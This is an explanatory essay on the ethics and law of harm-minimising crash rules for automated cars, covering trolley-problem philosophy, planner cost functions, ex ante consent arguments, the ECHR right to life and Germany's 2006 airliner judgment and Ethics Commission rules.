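# Rules that choose whom to harm: the ethics and law of harm-minimising decisions in automated systems

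## What a harm-minimising rule is and why it raises a question

A harm-minimising rule is a decision rule, fixed before the event, that picks the action with the least expected harm even when this shifts harm from some people to others. The expected harm of an action is the probability of each injury or death multiplied by its severity, summed over everyone affected. Such a rule matters most in an unavoidable-harm situation, where every action puts someone at risk of death or injury. Road vehicles are the usual example. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within set conditions. When an ADS cannot stop the car in time, it still has to steer somewhere, and where it steers depends on software that people wrote or trained long before.

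SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, grades automation from level 0, where a human does all the driving, to level 5, where a human can no longer intervene. From level 4 upward, the car does not need a human. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, adds that modified versions of the same dilemmas can already arise with driver-assistance systems at the lower levels.

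The philosopher Patrick Lin argues in *Autonomes Fahren* (edited by Maurer, Gerdes, Lenz and colleagues, 2015) that a car cannot always just brake, because hard braking may itself be dangerous on a wet road or with another car close behind.

### The three-option case

Suppose an automated car comes round a bend and finds three people crossing the road, too close for it to stop. It can brake in its lane and endanger the three, swerve onto the pavement and endanger one bystander, or swerve into a barrier and endanger its own passenger. Each option puts no one else at risk.

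| Option | Who is at risk | Risk of death for each | Total risk | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | three people crossing | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B: swerve onto the pavement | one bystander | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C: swerve into a barrier | the passenger | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If only deaths count, and all count equally, the total is the expected number of deaths, and minimising it selects B. Maximin, which chooses the option whose worst-off person fares best, selects A, because nobody's risk there exceeds 0.20. Another rule minimises the total but forbids endangering an uninvolved party, meaning a person who took no part in creating the traffic risk, such as someone standing on the pavement. That rule excludes B and selects C, because C's total of 0.50 is less than A's 0.60.

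The disagreement depends on the estimates. If each person crossing faced a risk of 0.13, option A would total 0.39 and all three rules would select it. Lin's example in *Autonomes Fahren* uses the same kind of arithmetic. A car with one occupant is about to collide with a school bus, putting thirty people in danger, each with a one-in-three chance of dying. The car could instead drive off a cliff, which would certainly kill the occupant. The collision has ten expected deaths and the cliff has one, so minimising expected deaths means driving off the cliff. If the bus were a car carrying one person, the collision would have only 0.67 expected deaths, and the same reasoning would keep the car on the road.

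### Foot's tram and Thomson's trolley

Philosophers had a stock of cases like these long before anyone tried to automate a car. Their inventors wanted them for something else.

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer it from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. She thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer for the one man. She compared this with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent person and having that person executed. The judge would also be sacrificing one life to save five, but most people find this appalling.

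One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, used by Catholic moralists, which holds that people may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm they may not aim at. The driver's plan still succeeds if the man on the track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives, whereas the judge needs the victim dead. Foot thought this explanation inadequate. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by making a gas whose fumes will kill a sixth, whom nobody can move. Nobody aims at his death or has any use for it, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot thought the cases differ because negative duties (not to injure people) are generally stricter than positive duties (to bring them aid). The tram driver will injure somebody either way, so two negative duties conflict and the driver should do the least injury. The judge would be injuring one person in order to aid others. Foot added,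 almost in passing, that it may also matter whether the person about to suffer is "uninvolved in the threatened disaster".

Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem in 1976, identified a weakness in this answer. In *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985), the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing at a switch. A passer-by who does nothing kills nobody and only lets five people die. Foot's principle therefore forbids the passer-by to turn the trolley, but Thomson believed that turning it is permissible. She contrasted this with a case in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man off a footbridge onto the track below. Everyone she asked said that pushing him would be wrong.

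Her explanation changed over time. In her 1976 paper, quoted in *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021), she held that someone who turns the trolley does something to the threat, while someone who pushes the man does something to a person. She thought turning the trolley was permissible only if the one man had no stronger claim to be spared than the five. For example, a convalescent eating lunch on the track at the mayor's invitation has a stronger claim than workmen who are paid extra for the danger, but a schoolboy who climbed the fence and ignored the warning signs has a weaker one.

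By 1985 Thomson was framing the point in terms of rights. She argued that one may redirect a threat already heading for five people onto one, provided that the means of doing so do not themselves infringe a stringent right of that one person. Turning the trolley onto the side track does not wrong the man there if it happens to miss him, but shoving a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. Thomson considered the simpler idea that the shove is wrong because it uses the man as a means, but rejected it because of a case in which the side track loops back to the main line and only the body of the man on it keeps the trolley from the five. The passer-by would need that man too, yet she still thought it permissible to turn the trolley.

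In 2008, Thomson's student Alex Friedman persuaded her to abandon her earlier view that the passer-by may turn the trolley. Mahon takes this as a vindication of Foot. Others still hold the earlier view, and Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection under the same title, counts Frances Kamm and William FitzPatrick among them.

So the verdict on the switch is in dispute, and most of this literature used the verdicts only as a starting point. Lillehammer describes the puzzle as explaining why people judge two cases differently when the resulting harms are the same. Foot and Thomson took it as given what one should do in each case and looked for the reason, so Kirchmair concludes that programmers cannot simply derive a car's rules from their examples. German criminal lawyers had used similar cases even earlier to ask whether to punish a person who had already acted, and the Moral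 Machine survey later used them to collect public preferences about cars.

Foot's and Thomson's examples fit the three-option case only loosely. The car resembles Foot's tram driver more than Thomson's passer-by, because it will hit somebody or something whichever way it goes. Foot's reasoning would favour B, the option with the least injury, unless it matters that the bystander is uninvolved, and her one remark on that point doesn't settle it. Her example also assumes that the tram is certain to kill, whereas an automated car can only estimate what will happen.

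### How a planner selects a path

Those estimates go to the planner, the part of an automated driving system that generates possible paths and selects one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a research planner with published code, so anyone can follow its steps.

The car first detects the other road users and works out their positions and speeds. A neural network then predicts where each of them will go, as a probability distribution around the most likely path. Meanwhile, the planner generates candidate paths for the car. For each candidate path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would cause.

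The harm figure runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a formula that Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to American crash records. Its main input is the sudden change in speed that a collision would cause. For party A, this change grows with the other party's share of the combined mass, *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B), so a cyclist hit by a car gets a much higher harm figure than the car does. The formula uses one set of coefficients for vehicle occupants and another for pedestrians and cyclists. It does not use age, sex or other personal characteristics.

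Next the planner sorts the paths into classes by validity. A path whose risk exceeds a preset maximum remains available only if no better path exists. The planner then scores the paths in the best available class with a cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. In normal driving, the score combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. When no valid path remains, only risk counts. The car follows the chosen path for one time step, and then the procedure starts again.

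This routine keeps the car behind a group of cyclists when overtaking would be too risky. When harm is unavoidable, the car uses the same calculation with fewer terms, and nothing in it looks like a decision about whom to hit.

### Constraints, weights and learned behaviour

A designer can state a preference about victims directly, as a constraint. The software might exclude every path that crosses a pavement with a person on it, which removes option B before any scoring. Sooner or later, though, a situation will arise in which every path breaks some constraint, and the software must still return one. Designers commonly handle this by replacing the constraint with a very large penalty, which in effect prohibits a path while a permitted one exists and is weighed against other factors when none does. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues relaxes its maximum risk in a similar way.

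The numbers in the cost function can also encode the preference. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) uses the simplest design, which computes a risk value for each path and chooses the path with the lowest. Geisslinger and colleagues combine several terms: the average risk, the inequality of risk between people, the worst harm that anyone might suffer, and a discount for road users whose conduct created the danger. Their version of maximin ignores probability, so it would rank the options equally in the three-option case, where everyone at risk could die.

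A simplified scoring rule shows the effect of a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Each option scores (1 − *w*) × total risk + *w* × highest individual risk, and the car chooses the option with the lowest score. Option A scores 0.60 − 0.40*w*, while B scores 0.40 and C scores 0.50 whatever *w* is. Below *w* = 0.5 the car swerves at the bystander, and above it the car brakes in its lane and endangers the people crossing, so changing this one parameter changes who is put in danger. The car never chooses C, because C is worse than B on both measures. To get C, a designer has to treat the bystander differently from everybody else, either by adding a constraint or by giving extra weight to the bystander's risk.

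Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measured this kind of shift in simulation. They ran one planner through 683 traffic scenarios with three settings, which minimised the risk as it appears from the car's own position ("egoistic"), from the position of the other road users ("altruistic"), or the average of the two ("collective"). At one junction, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the other two settings made it wait. Moving from egoistic to collective raised the car's own risk score by 7 to 9 per cent and lowered that of each other road user by 8 to 22 per cent. The altruistic setting produced the highest combined risk because it shifted so much risk onto the car. The percentages may not carry over to real streets, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car and Tolksdorf and colleagues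 assigned by hand how uncertain other road users were about its movements. It is harder to doubt that the setting redistributes risk, and it does so without any of the formulas specifying a victim.

In some systems, nobody writes the preference down. Tesla trains a single neural network to turn sensor inputs into driving controls. *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes the company's vice president Ashok Elluswamy, who says that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and that training on human driving gives them values in line with human ones. His examples are mild, such as whether to steer round a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, and his account is a developer's description of the design, without measurements to support it. Recordings of ordinary driving presumably contain very few cases where a driver had to choose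 between victims, so the network would have to extrapolate in the three-option case, and no line of code states what it would do. The practical way to find out is to run the system through many such scenes and count its choices.

A system can also combine written and learned rules. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues has an explicit cost function, but a neural network supplies the predictions it uses. If that network were less accurate about cyclists than about cars, the planner could choose a different path even though the formula stayed the same.

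### How a rule differs from a reflex

A human driver in the three-option case would have perhaps a second to react. Kirchmair observes that traffic law has so far had to accept the outcome as something like fate, because a split-second reaction is not comparable to a considered decision. Engineers who set a weight have months and can consult colleagues. They decide before the event (ex ante), when nobody knows who will be affected, whereas a court or a bereaved family judges the same decision afterwards (ex post), when the victims are known.

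The same rule also applies every time a case comes up. Suppose the cars of one fleet meet the three-option case a hundred times. If they minimise the total, about 40 people die, all of them bystanders on pavements. Under maximin about 60 die, all of them crossing the road, and if the rule protects bystanders about 50 die, all of them passengers. A hundred human drivers would probably not all take the same option, and nobody would have decided which group died. Whoever chose the fleet's rule did decide that, even if they didn't think of it that way. Kirchmair adds that across millions of cars and kilometres, even the most extraordinary situation is more likely to occur somewhere.

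Every car in the fleet also repeats the software's mistakes. If the software estimates the risk to each person crossing at 0.20 when it is really 0.10, it calculates 0.60 expected deaths for option A instead of 0.30. Every car that faces this choice will then swerve onto the pavement, even though braking would result in fewer expected deaths.

### What is right, what designers may program, and who answers for it

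Much of the argument about such rules runs these questions together, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Whether A, B or C is the right thing to do is a moral question about an act, and Foot's duties and Thomson's rights bear on it directly. Whether a manufacturer may build that answer into every car is also a question about authority and consent. Someone could think B the best action and still deny that a company may adopt it as policy for people it has never asked. In Lin's cliff example, a driver who chooses to go over the edge to spare a busload of children may be doing the most ethical thing available, but Lin objects to a car doing so without its owner's knowledge, calling the sacrifice "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not". The inference from a single act to a general policy also fails in law, because a court that excuses one driver afterwards is not recommending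 the manoeuvre for a fleet.

A harm-minimising rule also raises the question of who answers for the result. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* calls it absurd to place a moral obligation not to kill on the vehicle, but quite reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives. That is easiest where an engineer set a weight by hand, and harder where a network learned its behaviour from thousands of drivers, although somebody still chose the data and decided to release the car. Answering for a death does not always imply that the choice was wrong. In 1985 Thomson suspected that the passer-by who turns the trolley wrongs the one man, though permissibly, by making him bear the harm so that the others are saved. If the same holds for the bystander on the pavement, the family may have a claim against somebody even if B was the right manoeuvre and the manufacturer was entitled to program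 it.

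## The case for reducing total expected harm

Defenders of a harm-minimising rule accept that option B in the three-option case is terrible for the bystander, but argue that if a car must endanger someone, it should endanger as few lives as possible.

### Counting deaths across a fleet

The simplest argument is consequentialist, meaning it judges a rule only by its results. Over a hundred repetitions of the three-option case, about 40 people would die under the rule that minimises total harm, fewer than under either of the other rules. Drawing lots among the three options would lead to about 50 deaths. No mixture of the options can bring the number below 40, because an average is never lower than the lowest figure in it. The same reasoning applies to a fleet that meets thousands of different situations, since choosing the option with the least expected harm every time also produces the lowest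 total expected harm.

Kirchmair argues that cars designed to avoid deciding whom to harm would kill more people in the long run than cars that always protect the larger group. A car that never changes course hits the larger group whenever it is already heading for them, and one that picks at random still hits them some of the time, though less often.

Another alternative to minimising harm is to program cars to always protect their occupants, which in Lin's cliff example would mean hitting the school bus. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that, on roads shared by automated and human-driven cars, everyone would be safer in the long run if automated cars minimised harm instead. It gives this as one reason why firms should accept a restriction on how they program their cars.

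The argument depends on reasonably good estimates. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) objects that real emergencies are uncertain and that nobody can calculate in advance who would be injured. Expected harm is a way of deciding under uncertainty, so the obstacle is missing information rather than uncertainty itself. Kirchmair thinks software may well be able to count the people at risk on each path, but will probably not be able to predict who would suffer life-threatening injuries any time soon. In the three-option case, a car that could only count people would avoid the path with three people but have no basis for choosing between the bystander and the passenger, since each is the only person at risk on one of the other paths.

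The case for harm minimisation also assumes that imposing the rule changes nothing else, which may be false. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) cite a warning by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, who surveyed attitudes to such cars. If a law required harm minimisation, people might put off buying automated cars for so long that the delay killed more people than the rule saved. Suppose the rule saves 20 lives a year compared with some alternative, and automated cars as a whole save 1,000 a year. The rule would then take 50 years to save as many lives as a one-year delay would lose. A consequentialist who believed those figures would have to oppose the law, even if minimising harm were clearly the better choice in any single crash.

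A further difficulty is that the rule saves all 50 passengers who would die under option C but kills 40 bystanders who would otherwise have lived. To a consequentialist, it makes no difference that different people die, because each death counts the same. Anyone who thinks it does matter will want to know why the rule is good for the people it endangers. The ex ante argument is an attempt to explain why.

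### Choosing before anyone knows their role

*Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2016) examines a car that weighs potential victims against each other to minimise the number and severity of injuries. Their ex ante argument for this rule is that, before an accident, nobody knows whether they will be crossing the road, standing on the pavement or sitting in the car, and everyone's own risk is lowest under the rule. When the rule is set, it therefore serves everyone's interests, including those of the people it later kills.

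Suppose that each of the five people in the three-option case is equally likely to fill any of the five roles. Under option A, each has a three-in-five chance of being one of those crossing, who face a risk of 0.20 each, so their overall risk is 3/5 × 0.20 = 0.12. Under B, each has a one-in-five chance of being the bystander, who faces a risk of 0.40, so the overall risk is 1/5 × 0.40 = 0.08. Under C, it is 1/5 × 0.50 = 0.10. All five would choose B, even if each cared only about their own safety.

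| Person | Risk under A | Risk under B | Risk under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to fill any of the five roles | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Always crossing the road | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Always on the pavement | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always in the car | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first row is the total risk divided by five. The result holds generally because, when the chances are equal, whatever minimises the total also minimises each person's share of it. Hübner and White trace the reasoning to the economist John Harsanyi, who used it in the 1950s to argue for a utilitarian distribution of goods. In his model, a person has a probability of 1/*N* of landing in each of *N* positions in a society. If position *i* is worth *U*ᵢ to whoever holds it, the person's expected utility is Σ(1/*N*)*U*ᵢ, which equals the society's average utility. A self-interested person who knows nothing else will therefore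 choose the society with the highest average. In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller applied the same reasoning to crashes and concluded in favour of minimising harm.

The argument has had some influence in Germany. In January 2017 Nida-Rümelin briefed the ethics commission of the transport ministry, then called the BMVI, on dilemma situations, and the commission later accepted the ex ante argument in part. Nida-Rümelin later took a stricter line. In *Digital Humanism*, first published in German in 2018, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) reject any calculation that weighs one human life against another.

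### People who are always on the pavement

The ex ante argument depends entirely on the equal chances. A person who is only ever on the pavement faces no risk under A and a risk of 0.40 under B. For that person, the harm-minimising rule is the worst of the three, and they have no self-interested reason to agree to it.

The chances don't have to be very unequal for this to happen. If a person has probability *p* of being the bystander, and the other four roles are equally likely, their risk is 0.15(1 − *p*) under A, 0.40*p* under B and 0.125(1 − *p*) under C. At *p* = 0.20 option B is the safest, as before. Above about 0.24 option C is the safest, so someone with a one-in-four chance of being the bystander is better off if the car hits the barrier.

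A defender can reply that nobody should judge a rule by one kind of accident. In a second case, the car is skidding towards three people on the pavement, each of whom would face a 0.20 risk of death, and can avoid them only by steering into one person who is crossing, whose risk would be 0.40. Minimising total expected deaths means steering, which protects the people on the pavement. If the two cases are equally common, the rule causes 0.40 expected deaths among people on pavements for each pair of cases, while always holding course causes 0.60. Even someone who never steps off the pavement would then prefer the rule.

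This reply works for only some alternatives. The second case has to make up more than 40 per cent of the two kinds combined, which seems unlikely because cars spend nearly all their time on the road. People on the pavement would do better still under the rule that minimises total harm but never endangers an uninvolved party, because they would suffer no harm under it in either case.

A defender might also argue that if automated cars crash much less often than human drivers, a person on the pavement could be safer than today even if every car followed the harm-minimising rule. That would be a good reason to tolerate the rule, but not to choose it over the other rules, because the person would benefit from automation under those rules too.

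The most promising reply treats people's equal chances of occupying each position as a moral constraint. Hübner and White note that Harsanyi imposed equal chances in this way to make the choice fair, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat them as a fact because people cannot predict which position they will occupy. That factual claim is false for anyone who walks everywhere. The moral constraint avoids this objection because it only requires people to choose as though they could turn out to be anybody. But such a choice no longer expresses each person's self-interest, and the pedestrian has not really agreed to anything. The argument then becomes a vivid way of restating the consequentialist's original belief that everyone's risk counts equally.

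### Agreement that nobody gave

Even where the chances are equal, the agreement is hypothetical. The five people would choose B if asked, but nobody has asked them. This leaves open whether it is enough that they would have had good reason to agree.

Hübner and White doubt that making everyone better off ex ante is enough to justify a rule, because the same reasoning supports a scheme that hardly anyone would accept. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery" in a society that has perfected organ transplants. Everyone receives a number. Whenever two or more patients could be saved with the organs of one healthy person, and no other organs are available, a computer draws a number and doctors kill whoever holds it. Fewer people die overall, and each person is more likely to receive an organ than to be killed for one. By that reasoning, people would have no grounds for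 refusing the lottery.

The obvious answer is that the car, like Foot's tram, will injure somebody whichever way it goes, while the surgeon injures nobody unless he operates. Hübner and White concede that Foot might well have seen the crash this way. The answer is good, but it relies on the difference between injuring people and failing to save them, which the calculation of individual risk leaves out. Anyone who gives it is adding a second principle to the ex ante argument, and has to explain why that principle does not also protect the bystander, whom the car would not injure if it braked.

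Public opinion gives the argument uneven support. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, as Hübner and White report them, most people praised cars that would sacrifice their occupants to reduce casualties, but a majority would not buy one. Klampfer (2022), in *Ethical and Political Dilemmas of Programming Autonomous Vehicles*, treats this as a coordination problem. Each of us would like other people to ride in cars that reduce total harm, but would rather ride in one that puts its passengers first. A person may therefore refuse to buy a harm-reducing car and still want everyone to have one, just as people who would never donate to the treasury may vote for a tax. Klampfer thinks the problem is solvable in principle if society is willing to limit consumer choice, which in practice means a mandatory setting. This account explains why people are reluctant to buy the cars, but it is less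 good at explaining why respondents also objected to regulations that would impose the rule on everyone.

In *Autonomes Fahren*, Lin recommends that manufacturers warn the wider public, not only their customers, that people who never use an automated car could still become victims, and that a greater overall good might justify this. A warning at least lets people protest before the cars arrive. But it doesn't amount to consent, because someone who disagrees can hardly stay away from every street. If the rule is legitimate for people who reject it, the reason must be the authority of whoever imposed it or the number of lives it saves.

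### The helmeted cyclist

Suppose a car has to hit one of two cyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so minimising expected harm means hitting that rider.

Minimising expected harm has an odd result when a car must hit one of two cyclists. Suppose a cyclist who is hit has a 0.20 risk of dying without a helmet and a 0.15 risk with one. If neither wears a helmet, the expected harm is equal and the car picks at random, so each has a 0.10 risk of dying. If one puts on a helmet, the car always hits that rider, whose risk rises to 0.15 while the other's falls to zero. In this situation, a helmet makes its wearer worse off unless it cuts the risk of dying when hit by more than half.

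Lin observes in *Autonomes Fahren* that crash-optimising software might systematically discriminate against large vehicles or Volvos, and that choosing which kind of object to hit closely resembles a targeting algorithm. A driver who paid extra for a strong car would then be more likely to be hit because of it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss how such a rule could increase the risk for particular groups and give people an incentive to buy less protection.

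The objection is weaker than it looks as a point about incentives. In most collisions the car has no choice of victim, and a helmet lowers its wearer's risk by 0.05. When the car does have a choice, the helmet in the example raises that risk by the same amount. Wearing one would stop being worthwhile only if such choices were as common as ordinary collisions, and everyone in this debate agrees that they are rare. People might still overreact to news of the rule.

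If people stopped wearing helmets because of the policy, a consequentialist could change the formula. The resulting deaths are part of the harm that the policy causes, so the best policy may be for cars to ignore helmets altogether. This would raise the risk only slightly, from 0.15 to an average of 0.175, because the car would pick at random between a risk of 0.15 and one of 0.20.

That deals with the incentive but not the unfairness. The cautious rider bears the danger because the other rider took less care, and this seems wrong even if nobody changes their behaviour as a result. If helmet use stayed the same, minimising total expected harm would again mean steering towards the helmeted rider. Anyone who still thinks the car should ignore the helmet is relying on fairness, and so accepts that something other than total harm matters.

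Defenders of the rule can accept that and keep most of their position. Hübner and White reject pure harm minimisation but would still apply it among people already involved in the crash. A regulator could similarly list facts that software must ignore, such as whether someone is wearing a helmet, and let it minimise expected harm using the rest. The regulator could not then claim that the rule always saves the most lives.

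### The state's duty to protect life

Kirchmair's legal argument for protecting the larger group starts from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects everyone's right to life. The article forbids states to kill intentionally and obliges them to take reasonable precautions against dangers they know or ought to know about. A state need not ban road traffic, but it must regulate the danger, for example by limiting drivers' blood alcohol. Kirchmair infers that if automated cars make roads much safer, the duty to protect life includes allowing them.

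The state's duty to protect life also covers how automated cars crash. If a state prohibits software from protecting the larger group, it lets people die whom the software could have saved. If it requires such software, it is responsible for the deaths in the smaller group. If it does not regulate the software, it leaves the decision to private parties. Kirchmair concludes that the state interferes with the right to life either way and must justify whatever it does. Doing nothing is therefore not automatically the safe choice, and the duty to protect life may favour protecting the larger group.

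One objection is that a state may not kill some innocent people to save others, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 in a case about hijacked airliners. Kirchmair replies that shooting down an airliner means certain death for identifiable passengers, whereas a planner compares the chances of avoiding harm along different paths. The bystander in option B, for example, has a 0.60 chance of surviving. Kirchmair adds that road users, unlike passengers on a hijacked plane and spectators in a stadium, face similar risks every day. They might therefore form a "hazard community" whose members could choose a rule without knowing whether they would end up in the larger or the smaller group.

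The second half of that reply repeats the ex ante argument, so it has the same problem of unequal exposure. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, whom Kirchmair cites in support on several other points, denies that road traffic creates such a community.

The distinction between killing and comparing probabilities has more force, though it weakens when applied to a fleet of cars. Nobody can say whether a particular bystander will die, but over a hundred repetitions about 40 will, and whoever approves the software can work that out beforehand. Kirchmair doesn't always rely on the distinction either, since he suggests that the duty to protect life may favour the larger group even when the smaller one is almost certain to die. In that case, comparing probabilities no longer separates the car from the airliner, and only the sizes of the groups and the shared risk of road traffic are left to justify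 the choice.

Kirchmair cites *Finogenov v. Russia*, a 2011 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, as a precedent. Russian authorities had used gas against terrorists holding hostages in Moscow's Dubrovka Theatre, and the gas also affected the hostages. The Court held that using the gas did not in itself violate the right to life, because the threat justified potentially lethal force. In Kirchmair's reading, the decisive factor was that the hostages had a real chance of survival. This suggests that a state may sometimes expose innocent people to a deadly risk without treating them as already dead.

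Kirchmair concedes that the cases differ in an important way, because the authorities also meant the gas to save the hostages it endangered. The bystander in the three-option case is safe until the car swerves, and gains nothing from the manoeuvre. *Finogenov* is a better match for a car that swerves dangerously to save its own passengers from something worse.

Other legal comparisons are less helpful. Article 2 allows lethal force in defence against unlawful violence, in making an arrest and in putting down a riot, but Kirchmair accepts that none of these exceptions covers a traffic dilemma. He also argues that the law already takes numbers into account, since it punishes genocide differently from murder and permits an attack in war if civilian deaths are proportionate to the military advantage. The first example is weak because genocide is defined by the intent to destroy a group, not the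 number of deaths. The second does show lawyers weighing deaths, but the law of war also permits much else that would be criminal in peacetime.

Kirchmair claims only that Article 2 arguably "neither prohibits nor prescribes" such programming. The drafters of the Convention never considered it, and he expects only a ruling by the Court to settle the question. Until then, states may have some freedom to adopt different rules, which the Court calls their margin of appreciation. A parliament that wanted a harm-minimising rule could therefore defend it under the Convention, though in Germany it would also have to reconcile the rule with the constitutional guarantee of human dignity.

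## The case against trading one life for others

The first article of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees human dignity. Kirchmair reports that most German legal scholars read this guarantee as a strict ban on offsetting lives, that is, on treating the death of some people as justified by the survival of others. Someone who accepts this ban can agree that option B in the three-option case has the fewest expected deaths and still deny that anyone may program a car to choose it.

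The moral view behind the ban is deontological: it holds that some acts are wrong because they break a norm, even if they have the best results. Its supporters believe that nobody may use a person merely as a means to other people's ends, or redirect a danger onto somebody who was safe in order to spare a larger number. They also think nobody owes strangers the sacrifice of their own life. In their view, the bystander on the pavement has a right not to be run over, even if hitting the bystander would save more people crossing the road.

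Eric Hilgendorf argues in *The dilemma of autonomous driving* that the number of lives makes no difference, because each life already has the highest possible value. Three lives do not outweigh one, and neither do 100,000. The law therefore cannot oblige one person to accept being killed for the benefit of the others.

Hilgendorf links the German version of this principle to the experience of National Socialism. A 1948 draft of the constitution began, "The state exists for the people, not the people for the state." After the war, heads of psychiatric asylums stood trial for murdering patients, and some claimed in their defence that they had let a certain number die to save many more. Hilgendorf concedes that this history explains the principle but does not prove it correct, although the principle is binding law in Germany either way.

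### The hijacked airliner

The best-known legal statement of this position is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. In January 2003, not long after the attacks of 11 September 2001, an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The authorities evacuated the city centre. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once his demands were met.

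Parliament responded to both events with the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that somebody meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to avert the danger. Fighter pilots first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft, and only the defence minister or the minister's deputy could order them to fire.

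Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the law, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). Although none of them had ever been on a hijacked plane, the court accepted their complaint because they flew often and could not be expected to wait until the air force shot down a plane they were on.

They won on two grounds. The first was that the federal parliament lacked the power to pass the law, because the Basic Law lets the armed forces help in disasters and grave accidents, but not with military weapons. The second was dignity. A statute may limit the right to life, but the court read that power together with the guarantee of dignity, which forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked aircraft are helpless and cannot escape. In the court's view, a state that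 shoots down the aircraft kills them "as a means to save others" and denies them the value that every human being has.

The Federal Constitutional Court then rejected five arguments for the power to shoot:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane. The court called this idea "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- It makes no difference that the passengers may be doomed anyway, because the constitution protects a life however little of it is left. Nor could anyone usually be sure that they were doomed.
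- The passengers have not become part of the weapon. To say so is to regard them as things.
- Even if citizens had a duty to die for the survival of the state, which the court left open, such a hijacking does not threaten the state's existence.
- The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

The judges saw no such obstacle to shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers on board. Attackers create the danger and can end it at any time by turning away, so holding them responsible for the consequences respects them as people who make their own choices. Section 14(3) was still void in that case because parliament had no power to enact it. The court did not decide whether a pilot who fired without legal authority would be guilty of a crime.

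The court's phrase "as a means" is doubtful if taken strictly. Under the doctrine of double effect, the passengers' deaths would count as a side effect, since the purpose is to stop the aircraft and their deaths do nothing to achieve it. Option B is similar, because the car would do even better if the pavement were empty. A strict ban on using people as a means therefore rules out neither shooting down the aircraft nor option B. The court's broader point, that nobody may dispose of a helpless person's life for the sake of others, does count against B.

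### Rules 7 to 9 of the Ethics Commission

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) applied similar reasoning to cars. The German transport minister had appointed its fourteen members, who included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, chaired it, and Hilgendorf led the working group on unavoidable harm. The commission agreed on twenty rules, which became the basis for Germany's 2021 statute on autonomous driving. Under Rule 5, designers should prevent dilemmas, for instance by limiting cars to controllable surroundings and making them drive defensively.

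Rule 7 requires a car, as far as the technology allows, to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The Commission knew this could go wrong, because damaging property might cause an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a region. It adopted the rule anyway, because cars could feasibly follow it and it was likely to reduce harm in most cases. This is a consequentialist reason for a general rule about crashes, so the Commission can't have objected to such rules in principle.

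Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. Such decisions depend on the situation and on how people behave in it, so designers cannot standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. The Commission noted that courts make such judgments afterwards, in light of the special circumstances, and said programmers could not readily turn them into general instructions.

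The Ethics Commission gave the example of a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and must either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. A car that makes this decision takes it away from the driver, even if it chooses correctly. The Commission feared that people would lose their moral self-determination in matters of life and death. This is a good reason not to program option C without the passenger's agreement. It matters much less to the choice between A and B, because the bystander and the people crossing don't get to decide even when a human is driving.

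Rule 8 also leaves the engineer without an instruction, and the car will still do something. Rule 9 is more specific:

| What Rule 9 covers | What it lays down |
|---|---|
| Personal characteristics, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution | Software must not distinguish between people by them |
| Offsetting victims against one another | Prohibited |
| General programming to reduce the number of injuries | "may be justifiable" |
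| Uninvolved parties | Those who take part in creating the traffic risk must not sacrifice them |

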